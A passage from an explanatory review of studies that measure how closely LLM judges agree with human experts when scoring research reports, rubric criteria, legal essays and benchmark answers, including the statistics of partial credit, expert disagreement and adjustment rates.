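Sharma and colleagues mention in passing that the judges fall 12 to 17 percentage points or more short of the "best human agreement", but they don't report the human figure. If the 12 points are measured from the best judge's 0.76 and the 17 from the worst judge's 0.72, the best human agreement would be about 0.88 or 0.89.

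They also point out that their judges beat the 0.709 reported for HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. This lead of one to five points means little, because the answers, criteria, human markers and judges all differ. HealthBench appeared in May 2025, so its judge is no newer than that. In both studies, judges used in 2025 reached the low or middle 0.70s.

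### What partial credit does to the figure

Allowing partial credit lowered Macro-F1 by 16 to 22 points compared with met/unmet scoring, to between 0.53 and 0.57. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping the scores separate good reports from bad ones. But the met/unmet figures come from the same verdicts, with "partially satisfied" counted as "not satisfied", and nobody marked the reports again using only two options. Merging two marks raises agreement even if nobody judges any better.

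An invented set of 100 criteria shows how large this effect can be.

| | Judge: met | Judge: partial | Judge: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: met** | 39 | 7 | 4 | 50 |
| **Expert: partial** | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| **Expert: unmet** | 5 | 6 | 19 | 30 |
| **Total** | 53 | 18 | 29 | 100 |

The F1 scores are 0.76 for "met", 0.26 for "partial" and 0.64 for "unmet", and their average, the Macro-F1, is 0.55. Counting "partial" as "unmet" removes the 12 disagreements between those two marks, so the judge and the expert agree on 75 criteria instead of 63, and Macro-F1 rises to 0.75. Both Macro-F1 scores come from the same set of verdicts, and they almost exactly match the figures in ResearchRubrics.

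So the result is good evidence that the judge and the annotators use the middle mark differently, but it doesn't show that a judge would mark more accurately with only two options. Merging also loses information, since a report that covers half of a requirement gets the same mark as one that ignores it. In ResearchRubrics, merging lowered the three agents' scores by six to eight points but left their order unchanged.

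### The same judge on different criteria

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the comparison with a very different kind of rubric. Its software starts from a Wikipedia article, follows links for up to three steps, and has a language model turn each link into a criterion, producing about 300 criteria per prompt. For a report on the history of roguelikes, a family of dungeon-exploration games, one criterion is whether the report identifies the 1980 game *Rogue* as the forerunner that gave the genre its name.

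Huang and colleagues compared three judges with "human-reviewed labels" on 3,695 criteria from 12 reports. Their appendix describes independent scoring, although the term suggests that people reviewed existing scores. For each criterion, two of ten annotators with PhD-level training gave marks without seeing each other's marks or the judges' verdicts, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Judge | Released | Met/unmet | With partial credit |
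|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 0.840 | 0.718 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.72 and 0.76 on ResearchRubrics and 0.893 in this study. The judge model can't be the reason for the difference, since it was the same in both. Both studies also used long research reports and counted partial credit as unmet, so the likelier reasons are the criteria and the human marks.

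DRBench Pro's criteria mostly test careful reading. Both the annotators and the judge are instructed to mark only what the report contains and not to fill gaps from their own knowledge. Checking whether a report names *Rogue* as the forerunner of a genre, for example, doesn't require a doctorate. The 0.893 is therefore strong evidence that the judge can find a stated fact in a long text, but weak evidence that it would notice a flawed experiment.

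With partial credit, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only nine points lower in this study, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 24 points lower and fell from second place to third. Huang and colleagues defined the middle mark quite precisely, as covering a substantive part of the requirement but omitting an essential detail. The judges still differed greatly in how well they applied it.

Close agreement on criteria also did not guarantee close agreement on whole reports. Three annotators rated each of 72 reports from 1 to 10, without seeing the automatic scores. The share of criteria met had a rank correlation of 0.60 with their overall ratings. A score that also accounted for how the facts in a report connect reached 0.83. Both scores used the same marks from the judge, so the improvement came entirely from how Huang and colleagues combined them.

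### Newer judges

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of newer judges. The researchers had 18 models judge research reports against 1,615 criteria. The reports averaged 7,100 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. Professional annotators with at least an undergraduate education marked every criterion, and the researchers had a separate group of their own do the same. Neither group saw the other's marks or the models' marks. The researchers then rechecked the text wherever the two groups disagreed.

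| Judge | Balanced accuracy on research reports |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) | 94.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 (2026) | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 91.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 88.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 51.6% |

The annotators marked 39% of these criteria as met, a split even enough that balanced accuracy is close to Macro-F1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is equivalent to a Macro-F1 of about 0.95, which matches the average for the two human groups when the researchers scored them against the final marks. The 2024 model did only slightly better than random guessing.

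Judging from the older models' results, the task must have become easier to agree on. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from 2025, scored 85.6% here, well above GPT-5's score on ResearchRubrics. The rise from about 0.74 to 0.95 within a year therefore doesn't show that judges improved by that much, even though some of the criteria come from ResearchRubrics itself.

Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a requirement to use the most up-to-date information when the task fixes no date. Removing these criteria can't raise agreement much by itself. If a judge disagrees with the annotators on 25% of criteria, and every removed criterion was among those, disagreement falls only to about 20% (19/94). Rechecking the human marks probably had a larger effect.

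Changing how the judge worked made little difference on research reports. In tests on a fifth of the data, stricter instructions changed six judges' results by between −4.0 and +1.0 points, and more flexible instructions by between −2.5 and +2.4. Having the judge mark several criteria in one response had small, mixed effects, which is mildly reassuring for benchmarks such as FrontierScience, where the judge marks the whole rubric at once.

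### Criteria that need professional knowledge

Peng and colleagues' annotators were skilled readers but not domain experts. Experts did mark the answers in ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as finance, consulting and physics. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with those experts on more than 3,400 answer-criterion pairs.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Equivalent Macro-F1 |
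|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 0.581 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.580 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 0.560 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 0.556 | 0.78 |

The experts marked the answers for ProfBench before this comparison, so they can't have seen these verdicts. Tkachenko and colleagues don't say whether the experts saw another model's marks while scoring for ProfBench.

Newer and larger models did no better here than GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.79 on these criteria, compared with the equivalent of 0.95 on Peng and colleagues' criteria. GPT-5 mini's verdicts were consistent on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, so random variation in the judging isn't the cause, at least for that model. Either the judges consistently miss something that the experts see, or some of the experts' marks and criteria are unreliable. There is some evidence for the second explanation.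 Tkachenko and colleagues left ProfBench's chemistry tasks out of their main experiments because the rubrics included vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision.

They also marked 367 of the criteria themselves, as non-experts, and agreed with the experts on 64.0% (kappa 0.281). GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts on 72.5% of the same criteria (kappa 0.455), so it was a better substitute for an expert than an educated layperson was. When criteria need professional knowledge, a judge's high agreement with lay annotators therefore can't replace a test against experts.

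### Smaller checks that report closer agreement

Several benchmark papers include a brief check of their own judge, usually with better results. In *SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI models answer questions about scientific papers, for instance by finding the table that supports a claim. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini from 2026, compares each answer with a reference answer using a rubric for that question. One expert marked 100 answers as incorrect, partial or correct without seeing the judge's marks or the names of the models. The judge's marks matched the expert's on 92% of the answers, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.866.

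This shows that agreement can remain high with partial credit when there is a reference answer. But with only 100 answers, the true rate could plausibly be between 85% and 96%, and a single expert's habits affect every mark.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports similar agreement on a task that is even easier to check. AI agents propose formulas to explain scientific data, and GPT-5.4-mini checks whether each formula satisfies the relevant scientific constraints. It can run code to do this, for example to test the formula at extreme values. On 135 items, its kappa against the majority vote of five domain experts was 0.82 (Macro-F1 0.91). The older GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored 0.77 on a different question: whether a model had reproduced a published formula from memory. It is unclear from the summary of these checks whether the experts saw the judges' verdicts.

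The smallest gap between LLM judges and experts is in *LABCOMPILER* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that repairs faulty laboratory protocols and turns them into instructions for people and machines. Two judges from 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the results. Eight biologists with three to five years of experience then scored a 30% sample, two biologists to each item, without seeing the judges' scores or the name of the system. The sample was probably large, because ten systems each repaired 2,000 test protocols, and 30% of those repairs alone would be 6,000.

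The experts' averages differed from the judges' averages by between −1.6 and +1.8 points out of 100. This mean signed error shows that the judges were neither generous nor harsh overall, but it does not show how often they were right about a particular repair.

Two points can matter even when comparing systems. On repairing protocols, the basic version of Li and colleagues' system beat the best language model working alone by 1.5 points. A judge that slightly favoured their system could produce that lead. The version that also drew on a memory of past repairs led by 8.6 points, which a slight bias is much less likely to explain.

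Some benchmarks use several judges to try to reduce such bias. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three models to mark AI agents' investigations of hacked computers against 280 checkpoints written by security experts. A panel can help if its members make different mistakes, and Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on average in research reports. But agreement within a panel is not evidence of agreement with experts, because its members may all lack the same knowledge.

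### Why the figures differ

The table puts the met/unmet results on the common scale, using the best judge in each study.

| Study | Who marked | Blind to the judge | Macro-F1 or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Nine annotators with STEM backgrounds | Not stated with the result | 0.76 |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | ProfBench's experts | To these judges | 0.79 |
| Huang and colleagues | PhD-level annotators, disagreements settled | Yes | 0.89 |
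| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Majority of five domain experts | Not stated with the result | 0.91 |
| Peng and colleagues | Two groups of annotators, disagreements settled | Yes | 0.95 |

The three highest figures come from studies that combined or rechecked several people's marks. When a single human marker makes a mistake, a judge that marked the criterion correctly is counted as disagreeing. If a judge and a single annotator are each right on 90% of criteria and make their mistakes independently, they agree on only 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The same judge would agree on 89% of criteria with the majority vote of five such annotators, which is right 99% of the time.

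Cleaner marks are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were right on 89% of criteria in both ResearchRubrics and DRBench Pro, the ResearchRubrics annotators would have to be wrong about one criterion in five to bring its average there down to 0.735.

The wording of the criteria explains some of the remaining disagreement. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro's Macro-F1 rose by one to three points. When they had a language model expand the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, it fell by 19 to 22 points. The annotators presumably used the original wording. If so, the judge was partly tested on requirements they never saw. Still, the results fit the pattern across studies that agreement is highest when a criterion names a particular fact, or when the judge can compare an answer with a reference or test it by running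 code.

Short answers explain little of the agreement between LLM judges and experts. Perplexity's reports in ResearchRubrics average about 1,800 words and Gemini's about 7,500, yet all three judges agreed with the annotators slightly more on Gemini's. Length may matter more beyond that range. Peng and colleagues also tested judges on records of AI agents writing software, which average 49,400 tokens. The best judge reached 89.4% on those, compared with 94.7% on research reports, and most judges' scores fell by more. Marking four or five criteria at once made every judge worse, often by more than ten points. But the software records differ from research reports in more than length, since a judge has to follow a long series of actions and corrections to decide what the agent did.

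None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026 as judges, and the judges are often older than the systems they score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored Claude Opus 5's reports for DRBench Pro, and GPT-5.4-mini scored the formulas GPT-6 proposed. A stronger judge might agree more closely with the experts, but the ProfBench results provide no evidence that a newer model automatically does.

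## How much do experts agree with one another?

Agreement between an LLM judge and an expert is best compared with agreement between two experts, measured on the same answers with the same statistic. A judge that matches an expert on 75% of criteria does much worse than a second expert would if two experts marking independently agree on 95% of those criteria, but better if they agree on only 70%. The judges in ResearchRubrics fell at least 12 points short of expert–expert agreement, but in some other studies LLM judges exceeded it.

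Mistakes by either expert lower the agreement between them, so an LLM judge that makes fewer mistakes can agree with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other. For example, two experts might each be right about whether a criterion is met 80% of the time, and a judge 90% of the time. If all their mistakes are independent, the experts agree with each other on 68% of criteria, and the judge agrees with each expert on 74%.

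The judge's lead over a single expert is larger when both are compared with the majority of three such experts. The judge agrees with that majority on 82% of criteria, while a fourth expert would agree with it on 74%.

A fair comparison between the judge and an expert leaves that expert's vote out of the panel's majority. Each of the three panel members agrees with the full panel's majority on 84% of criteria, but this figure is inflated because their own vote helps to form the majority. Comparing it with the judge's 82% would make the judge look slightly worse than the experts, although it makes half as many mistakes as they do.

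### Ten pairs of research reports

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report in *The Alien Space of Science* that an LLM judge agreed with experts more than the experts agreed with one another. They built a program that proposes unusual ideas for machine-learning research. An AI system ran small experiments on some of the ideas and wrote reports, and GPT-5.5 compared the reports in pairs and chose the better one in each.

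To check the choices GPT-5.5 made as a judge, the researchers recruited 50 people online. All had a graduate degree, plus either verified expertise in computer science or a specialization in AI. Each person compared one pair of reports using the judge's criteria, and five people compared each of the ten pairs. Two people who compared the same pair agreed only 58% of the time. The judge matched 34 of the 50 individual choices, or 68%, and it matched the majority's choice on eight of the ten pairs.

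People choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time on average, and would reach 58% or more in about one such study in eleven. These experts may therefore not have shared a view of which reports were better. The judge's 68% has a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%.

The split votes also limited how well any judge could do. Based on the reported figures, a judge that sided with the majority on all ten pairs would have matched only 72% or 76% of the individual choices, so 68% is close to the maximum.

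Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge follows the expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does. Ten pairs are too few to establish that, although they give some evidence that the judge is no worse. The researchers also have an interest in the result, because most of their evidence for the quality of the ideas comes from LLM judges, and two of the researchers co-founded a company that develops research-discovery tools.

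### Three examiners and a missing section of law

Experts may disagree because they make mistakes or because they apply different standards. A study of the Thai bar examination shows how hard it can be to tell which.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges score the same 15 essays, five on each of three commercial law questions. All of them worked from the question, a model answer and the official grading rules, without seeing one another's scores. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the three LLM judges that the researchers studied most closely.

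Three essays on one question account for nearly all of this gap. Without them, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges. In the question, a company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the Royal Gazette had not yet published it. Two of the former directors bought refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. According to the model answer, the seller can demand payment from the company, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects a seller who acted in good faith.

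One candidate reached the right conclusion without citing Section 1023/1. Examiners A, B and C gave the essay 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0 out of 10. The LLM judges Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6.0 and 5.5. The judges look accurate if the examiners' average of 5.3 is treated as the correct score, but no examiner gave a score close to that average.

Examiners A and B both noticed that the candidate left out Section 1023/1, but they judged the omission differently. A called the section the decisive provision and gave "minimal credit" because it was missing. B, who had written the model answer, considered it implicit in the reasoning. All three LLM judges also mentioned the omission. C's published assessment is only that the reasoning was acceptable, so C may or may not have noticed.

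General severity doesn't explain the low score either. On the 12 undisputed essays, A's average was 5.5, not far below B's 6.3 and C's 6.1, and A scored two of those essays higher than either colleague did. On the three disputed essays, A averaged 1.3, while B and C averaged 6.7 and 7.2.

A applied a different standard to one kind of omission, and the grading rules permit this. They give a correct conclusion 0 to 1 point if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 to 8 if it is "good", but don't specify which applies when a decisive section is missing. The essay supports both readings because the candidate argues that outsiders could not have known about the change of directors, which is close to a good-faith argument, but never mentions good faith.

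Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the examiners and judges all saw the same facts and differed only in how they classified them. That fits this essay better than the next one, which at least some of them must have misread. A wrote that the candidate had reached the right conclusion "by a wrong route" and had ignored the difference between registering a change and publishing it, but GPT-5.4 Pro credited the candidate with drawing that distinction. Claude credited the candidate with relying on Section 1023/1, while Gemini wrote that the candidate had not named it.

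Most of the LLM judges agreed with B and C. On the three disputed essays, 22 of the 26 judges gave an average of 5 points or more, and three averaged between 3 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with an average of 2.3, though it gave the first essay 5.5. This was true of large and small models from different companies. A developer who chooses the judge that best matches a panel's average will therefore tend to get the majority's standard, and close agreement among LLM judges would not show the developer that a qualified examiner applies a different one.

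With only three examiners, measured agreement depends heavily on who is on the panel. Alpha is 0.76 for examiners B and C alone but 0.36 when A is included, and the 95% confidence interval for all three is −0.09 to 0.71.

### A majority is easy to reach

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares LLMs with experts as readers of published papers rather than as judges of AI answers. It uses 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumors in mice causes breast cancer in people. Seven specialists in fields such as oncology and virology took part, and three of them appraised each paper without seeing the models' answers.

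At least two of the three experts chose the same option on 310 of 336 multiple-choice items, or 92%. Alpha was only 0.34.

The 92% is less impressive than it looks because some agreement is expected by chance. With two options, at least two of three people must agree. With four, at least two will agree 62.5% of the time if everyone guesses at random, and more often if one option is especially popular. The study attributes the low alpha to having only three experts per item, which gives one different answer a large effect. But a panel of three doesn't make alpha low by itself, since the Thai examiners reached 0.73 on their undisputed essays. Uneven use of the options may partly explain the low alpha.

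The experts disagreed mostly on matters of judgement. On 26 items, each of the three gave a different answer. Fifteen of these were about whether the evidence met a criterion for a cancer-causing microbe, six about whether the sample was large enough, and five about whether the findings applied to African populations. Experts directly contradicted each other on only four of the 336 items, where one thought the evidence supported a causal role and another thought it refuted one.

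The researchers replaced alpha with simpler measures of how closely pairs of answers matched. They added each model to the expert panel and checked whether the average match fell. Across all types of question, it fell significantly with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano. The researchers call the two GPT models indistinguishable from experts, but with only 24 papers, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

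### The alternative annotator test

A stricter approach is to assume that the judge is worse than an expert until the data show otherwise. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) designed a test that does this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They point out that nobody has established how high an F1 score or a kappa must be before a judge can replace a person. Their test instead compares the judge with each person in turn, and it needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items.

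1. Leave one expert out. For each answer, measure how close the judge's score is to the remaining experts' scores, and how close the left-out expert's score is to them.
2. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out expert, and the share on which the expert is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that a judge costs less than an expert. If the result is significant, the judge wins against this expert.
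4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for the extra false positives that come from running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Because of the allowance, a judge can pass even if it is slightly worse than the experts. A pass means that replacing an expert is worthwhile at the chosen ε.

The Thai scores can illustrate the first two steps, although 15 essays are too few for the full test. The table compares Claude 4.6 Opus with each examiner by root mean squared gap, the measure Calderon and colleagues suggest for numerical scores.

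| Examiner left out | Claude closer | Tie | Examiner closer | Claude's share | Examiner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 4 | 73% | 40% |
| B | 5 | 7 | 3 | 80% | 67% |
| C | 7 | 3 | 5 | 67% | 53% |

Claude's share is larger in all three comparisons, partly because it often gave a score between the examiners' scores. For example, A, B and C scored one essay at 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0, and Claude gave it 5.5. Claude's score is 4.5 points from A's and 2.5 from C's, a root mean squared gap of 3.6. B's score is 6 points from A's and 1 from C's, a gap of 4.3. Claude also has a smaller gap than A or C when each is compared with the other two examiners. When experts split into two camps, a compromise score can do best on this measure even if none of them would accept it.

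### What AltRA-Test changes

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to mark every item. Specialists rarely have time for that, and large projects usually divide the work. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by all three designers of the original test, removes this requirement.

Their version ignores who gave each mark. It draws a random sample of the items and picks three human marks for each. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's mark and compares alpha before and after the replacement. It repeats this many times with new samples.

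By default, the judge may increase disagreement, defined as 1 − alpha, by up to a tenth of its level among the people. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the mixed alpha must stay above 0.56. The judge passes if it stays within this limit in at least 95% of the samples.

In simulations with 100 items, 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human markers passed the test, as did fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. With 200 items, 98% of the more accurate judges passed. When people barely agree, the allowance becomes so large that even a judge giving random marks can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

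The test was run on 20 real datasets, none of which consists of long research answers. With one standard style of prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the judge. For example, every judge passed on one set of texts, and none passed on another. Passing on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that a judge would pass on a different kind.

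Like the original test, AltRA-Test favours the majority's standard. In the Thai study, replacing examiner B or C with Claude raises alpha from 0.36 to 0.39 or 0.44, while replacing A, the dissenter, raises it to 0.72. Omar and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations with two groups of markers who held different views. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed, and judges that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. Omar and colleagues propose testing each group separately, but this requires knowing the groups in advance and having at least three marks per item from each.

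### When the experts are wrong

Both tests treat the experts' marks as the standard, so neither can detect a mistake that the judge and the experts share. If all the experts accept a faulty experiment, a judge that spots the fault scores lower than one that misses it. Suppose a judge and an expert are each right on 85% of criteria. They agree on 74.5% of criteria if their mistakes are independent and on 100% if they make exactly the same mistakes, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases.

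Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. One of their datasets, a set of small photographs with established labels, did allow a check against known answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. However, people label these photographs correctly 94% of the time, and experts may be much less reliable on research questions.

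Even specialists who write the questions can get the answers wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from experts, who supplied their own solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers converted the answers to numbers that a program could check, partly to avoid errors an LLM judge might add.

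OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems. The researchers consulted the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers to all of those problems were right. Its final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50. Each uncorrected error would have counted as a failure by Astra and lowered its score by two percentage points.

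These corrections don't show how often experts are wrong. Chandra and colleagues describe re-examining solutions that conflicted with Astra's answers, but if Astra and an expert made the same mistake, Astra's answer would have counted as correct and the mistake would have gone unnoticed. The experts could also settle each dispute by redoing a calculation. Long research answers often can't be checked this way, so an expert's mistaken score is more likely to stay in the data as the standard for evaluating judges.

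## How often do experts change a score they are shown, and by how much?

Reviewers who see an LLM judge's scores usually reject few of them. In two reviews where people only had to accept or reject the judge's work, individual reviewers rejected between about 2.5% and 15% of it. Studies less often report how much the scores would have changed. Changes to 10% of scores can leave a benchmark's results unchanged or reverse them, depending on their size.

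### Twelve changes in 120 answers

Suppose experts review an LLM judge's scores for 120 research answers, each scored out of ten. They accept 108 scores and change the other 12.

| Change | Answers | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| Down by 1 | 8 | −8 |
| Down by 3 | 2 | −6 |
| Up by 2 | 2 | +4 |
| **All changes** | **12** | **−10** |

The adjustment rate is the share of reviewed scores that the experts change.

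adjustment rate = 12 / 120 = 10%

The rate of score changes counts a half-point correction the same as a nine-point one, so it should be reported with the average size of the changes. The mean signed and mean absolute changes correspond to the signed and absolute errors described earlier, but are based on the expert's score minus the judge's.

mean signed change = −10 / 120 = −0.08

The minus sign means that the experts lowered the scores on balance, so the judge was slightly too generous. The absolute version ignores direction.

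mean absolute change = (8 + 6 + 4) / 120 = 0.15

Dividing the same 18 points by the 12 changed scores gives an average of 1.5. A study that reports an "average change" has to specify which scores it averaged over, since the two averages here differ by a factor of ten. The average over all scores is the adjustment rate times the average over changed scores (0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15), so a reader who has any two of these figures can calculate the third.

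These figures don't show whether the benchmark's results would change. Suppose the 120 answers come from six AI systems, with 20 answers each. If the downward changes are spread evenly, each system's mean drops by about 0.12 and the ranking probably stays the same. If they all fall on one system, its mean drops by 14/20, or 0.7, so a system that led a rival by 6.9 to 6.4 would trail it by 0.2. The overall mean signed change is −0.08 in both cases.

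Whether a score change flips a pass/fail verdict depends on the original score. With a pass mark of 7 and scores in whole points, an answer that loses one point fails only if it had 7. An answer that loses three points fails if it had 7, 8 or 9, and an answer that gains two points passes if it had 5 or 6. The 12 changes could therefore flip all 12 verdicts or none. If all ten downward changes are to one system's answers, its pass rate could fall by as much as 50 percentage points. Flips in opposite directions cancel in an overall pass rate, so a study needs to count the flips themselves, as well as any systems that swap places in the ranking.

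### Five reviewers and ten reports

In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) present DualGraph, an AI system that writes long research reports. They tested it partly on DeepResearch Bench, where an LLM judge compares each report with a reference report on points such as depth and readability. To check the judge, they sampled five reports from DualGraph and five from OpenAI's Deep Research, with 254 criteria in all.

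Five people read each report and its reference without knowing which system had written the report. They also saw the judge's score and reasoning for every criterion, and marked them "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They did not give scores of their own, so we don't know how much they would have changed the judge's scores.

The reviewers may not have been domain experts. Shi and colleagues say only that the reviewers had research experience. DeepResearch Bench covers 22 fields, including science, finance and art, so the same five people are unlikely to have specialized in the subject of every report.

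The five experts found the LLM judge reasonable in 1,238 of their 1,270 individual judgements (97.5%). All five did so on 225 of the 254 criteria (88.6%). The 32 objections were spread over the other 29 criteria, so at least 26 criteria had a single objector and at most one had a majority against the judge.

The reviewers' objections were about as scattered as they could be. If the reviewers had objected at random at the same rate, their objections would have fallen on about 30 criteria. Shi and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.95 for agreement among the reviewers, but the same counts give a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two markers) of between 0.02 and 0.07. As in the annotation check by Ríos-García and colleagues, the reviewers agreed that the judge was nearly always acceptable but hardly agreed on where it was not.

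### Two financial experts

*FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial research writing, used financial experts as reviewers, and their objections coincided much more often. In one part of the benchmark, an AI system has to find and correct errors planted in a long text. In another, it writes an open-ended analysis of an event, such as how it will affect an industry and what could go wrong. Two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, scored the answers.

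The experts reviewed a tenth of each judge's outputs. They saw the question, the model answer, the AI system's answer, the rubric, and the judge's scores and explanation. Each expert separately labelled the judge's output valid or invalid.

On error correction, the experts rejected 495 and 464 of 6,840 outputs, or about 7% each. On open-ended analysis, they rejected 596 and 677 of 4,560, or 13% and 15%. The experts therefore objected to the judges' outputs about twice as often on the task that most resembles an open-ended research answer.

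These figures only approximate adjustment rates. The guidelines told the experts to accept an output that was "broadly consistent" with the rubric and their own view, so a score that was one point off could still count as valid. They could also reject an output for a poorly supported explanation even if the score was right. *FinReasoning* publishes a weighted mix of the two judges' scores, but the experts reviewed each judge separately.

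With more than one reviewer, the rate also depends on how many of them must object. The table shows this with rates calculated from the published counts.

| Review | Average reviewer objects | At least one objects | Most or all object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, five reviewers | 2.5% | 11% | 0.4% at most (three or more) |
| Zhu and colleagues, error correction, two experts | 7% | 8–9% | 5–6% (both) |
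| Zhu and colleagues, open-ended analysis, two experts | 14% | 17% | 11% (both) |

(The error-correction row has ranges because Zhu and colleagues give the experts' agreement as 6,552 outputs, which is 95.8%, and also as 97.25%.)

Adding reviewers raises the share of scores with at least one objection, even if the judge gets no worse. The 11% for open-ended analysis in *FinReasoning* is much better evidence of actual mistakes by the judge than the 11% for DualGraph's reviewers. Two financial experts separately rejected each output in the *FinReasoning* figure, while the DualGraph figure mostly consists of criteria that one reviewer in five objected to.

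### Eleven disputed verdicts, each by one step

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an audit that gives both the number and size of the score changes. The paper presents Brain Researcher, a platform that helps AI agents analyse brain scans. In one of its benchmarks, agents answer questions about methods and cite sources, and LLM judges decide whether each source supports the claim attached to it.

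Chen and colleagues checked a random 20% of the scored results from their benchmarks by hand against the recorded verdicts, which suggests that the auditor could see the verdicts. Their account does not identify the auditor, so it is unclear whether this was a neuroimaging specialist. The auditor confirmed 261 of the 272 verdicts and disputed the other 11 (4%).

All 11 were among the 245 verdicts on citations. The auditor confirmed all 27 of the other verdicts, which were about which analysis tool an agent chose and whether an answer matched a key. The rate for citations alone is therefore 4.5%.

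| Judge's verdict | Auditor's verdict | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Source is unrelated | Source partly supports the claim | 9 |
| Source fully supports the claim | Source partly supports the claim | 1 |
| Source is unrelated | Source contradicts the claim | 1 |

Chen and colleagues describe all of these as one-step differences. In one, the judge rated a source as unrelated to a claim about permutation-based testing, although the source dealt with that subject. In another, the judge rated a source as fully supporting a claim, although the source left out part of what the claim said.

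They conclude that the judges lean towards strictness and that the reported gains from using Brain Researcher are therefore conservative. They are right about the strictness, since nine of the changes would raise a verdict and only one would lower it. But the benchmark gives credit only for full support, so moving nine citations from "unrelated" to "partly supports" would not add a point to any agent's score. The only disputed verdict that could affect the score is the one where the judge was too generous, and even that might not, because a citation needs the votes of two of the three judges.

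The audit is good evidence that gross errors, such as calling an unrelated source fully supportive, were rare in these verdicts. It gives no reason to think the published scores are too low. Measuring the changes in steps on the judge's scale leads to a different conclusion about bias than measuring them in credit.

Chen and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.94 between the judge and the auditor. If the auditor saw the judge's verdicts, that figure isn't comparable with the kappas of 0.56 to 0.58 that Tkachenko and colleagues found, because their experts had never seen the judges' verdicts.

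### One rate that hides two

In *ECG-LLM*, Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) trained language models on the literature about electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. DeepSeek R1, an early 2025 model, labelled each answer correct or incorrect, using the passage the question came from as a guide. A medical expert then assessed 20 answers from one of the trained models.

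| Judge's label | Answers | Expert: correct | Expert: partly correct | Expert: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **20** | **16** | **1** | **3** |

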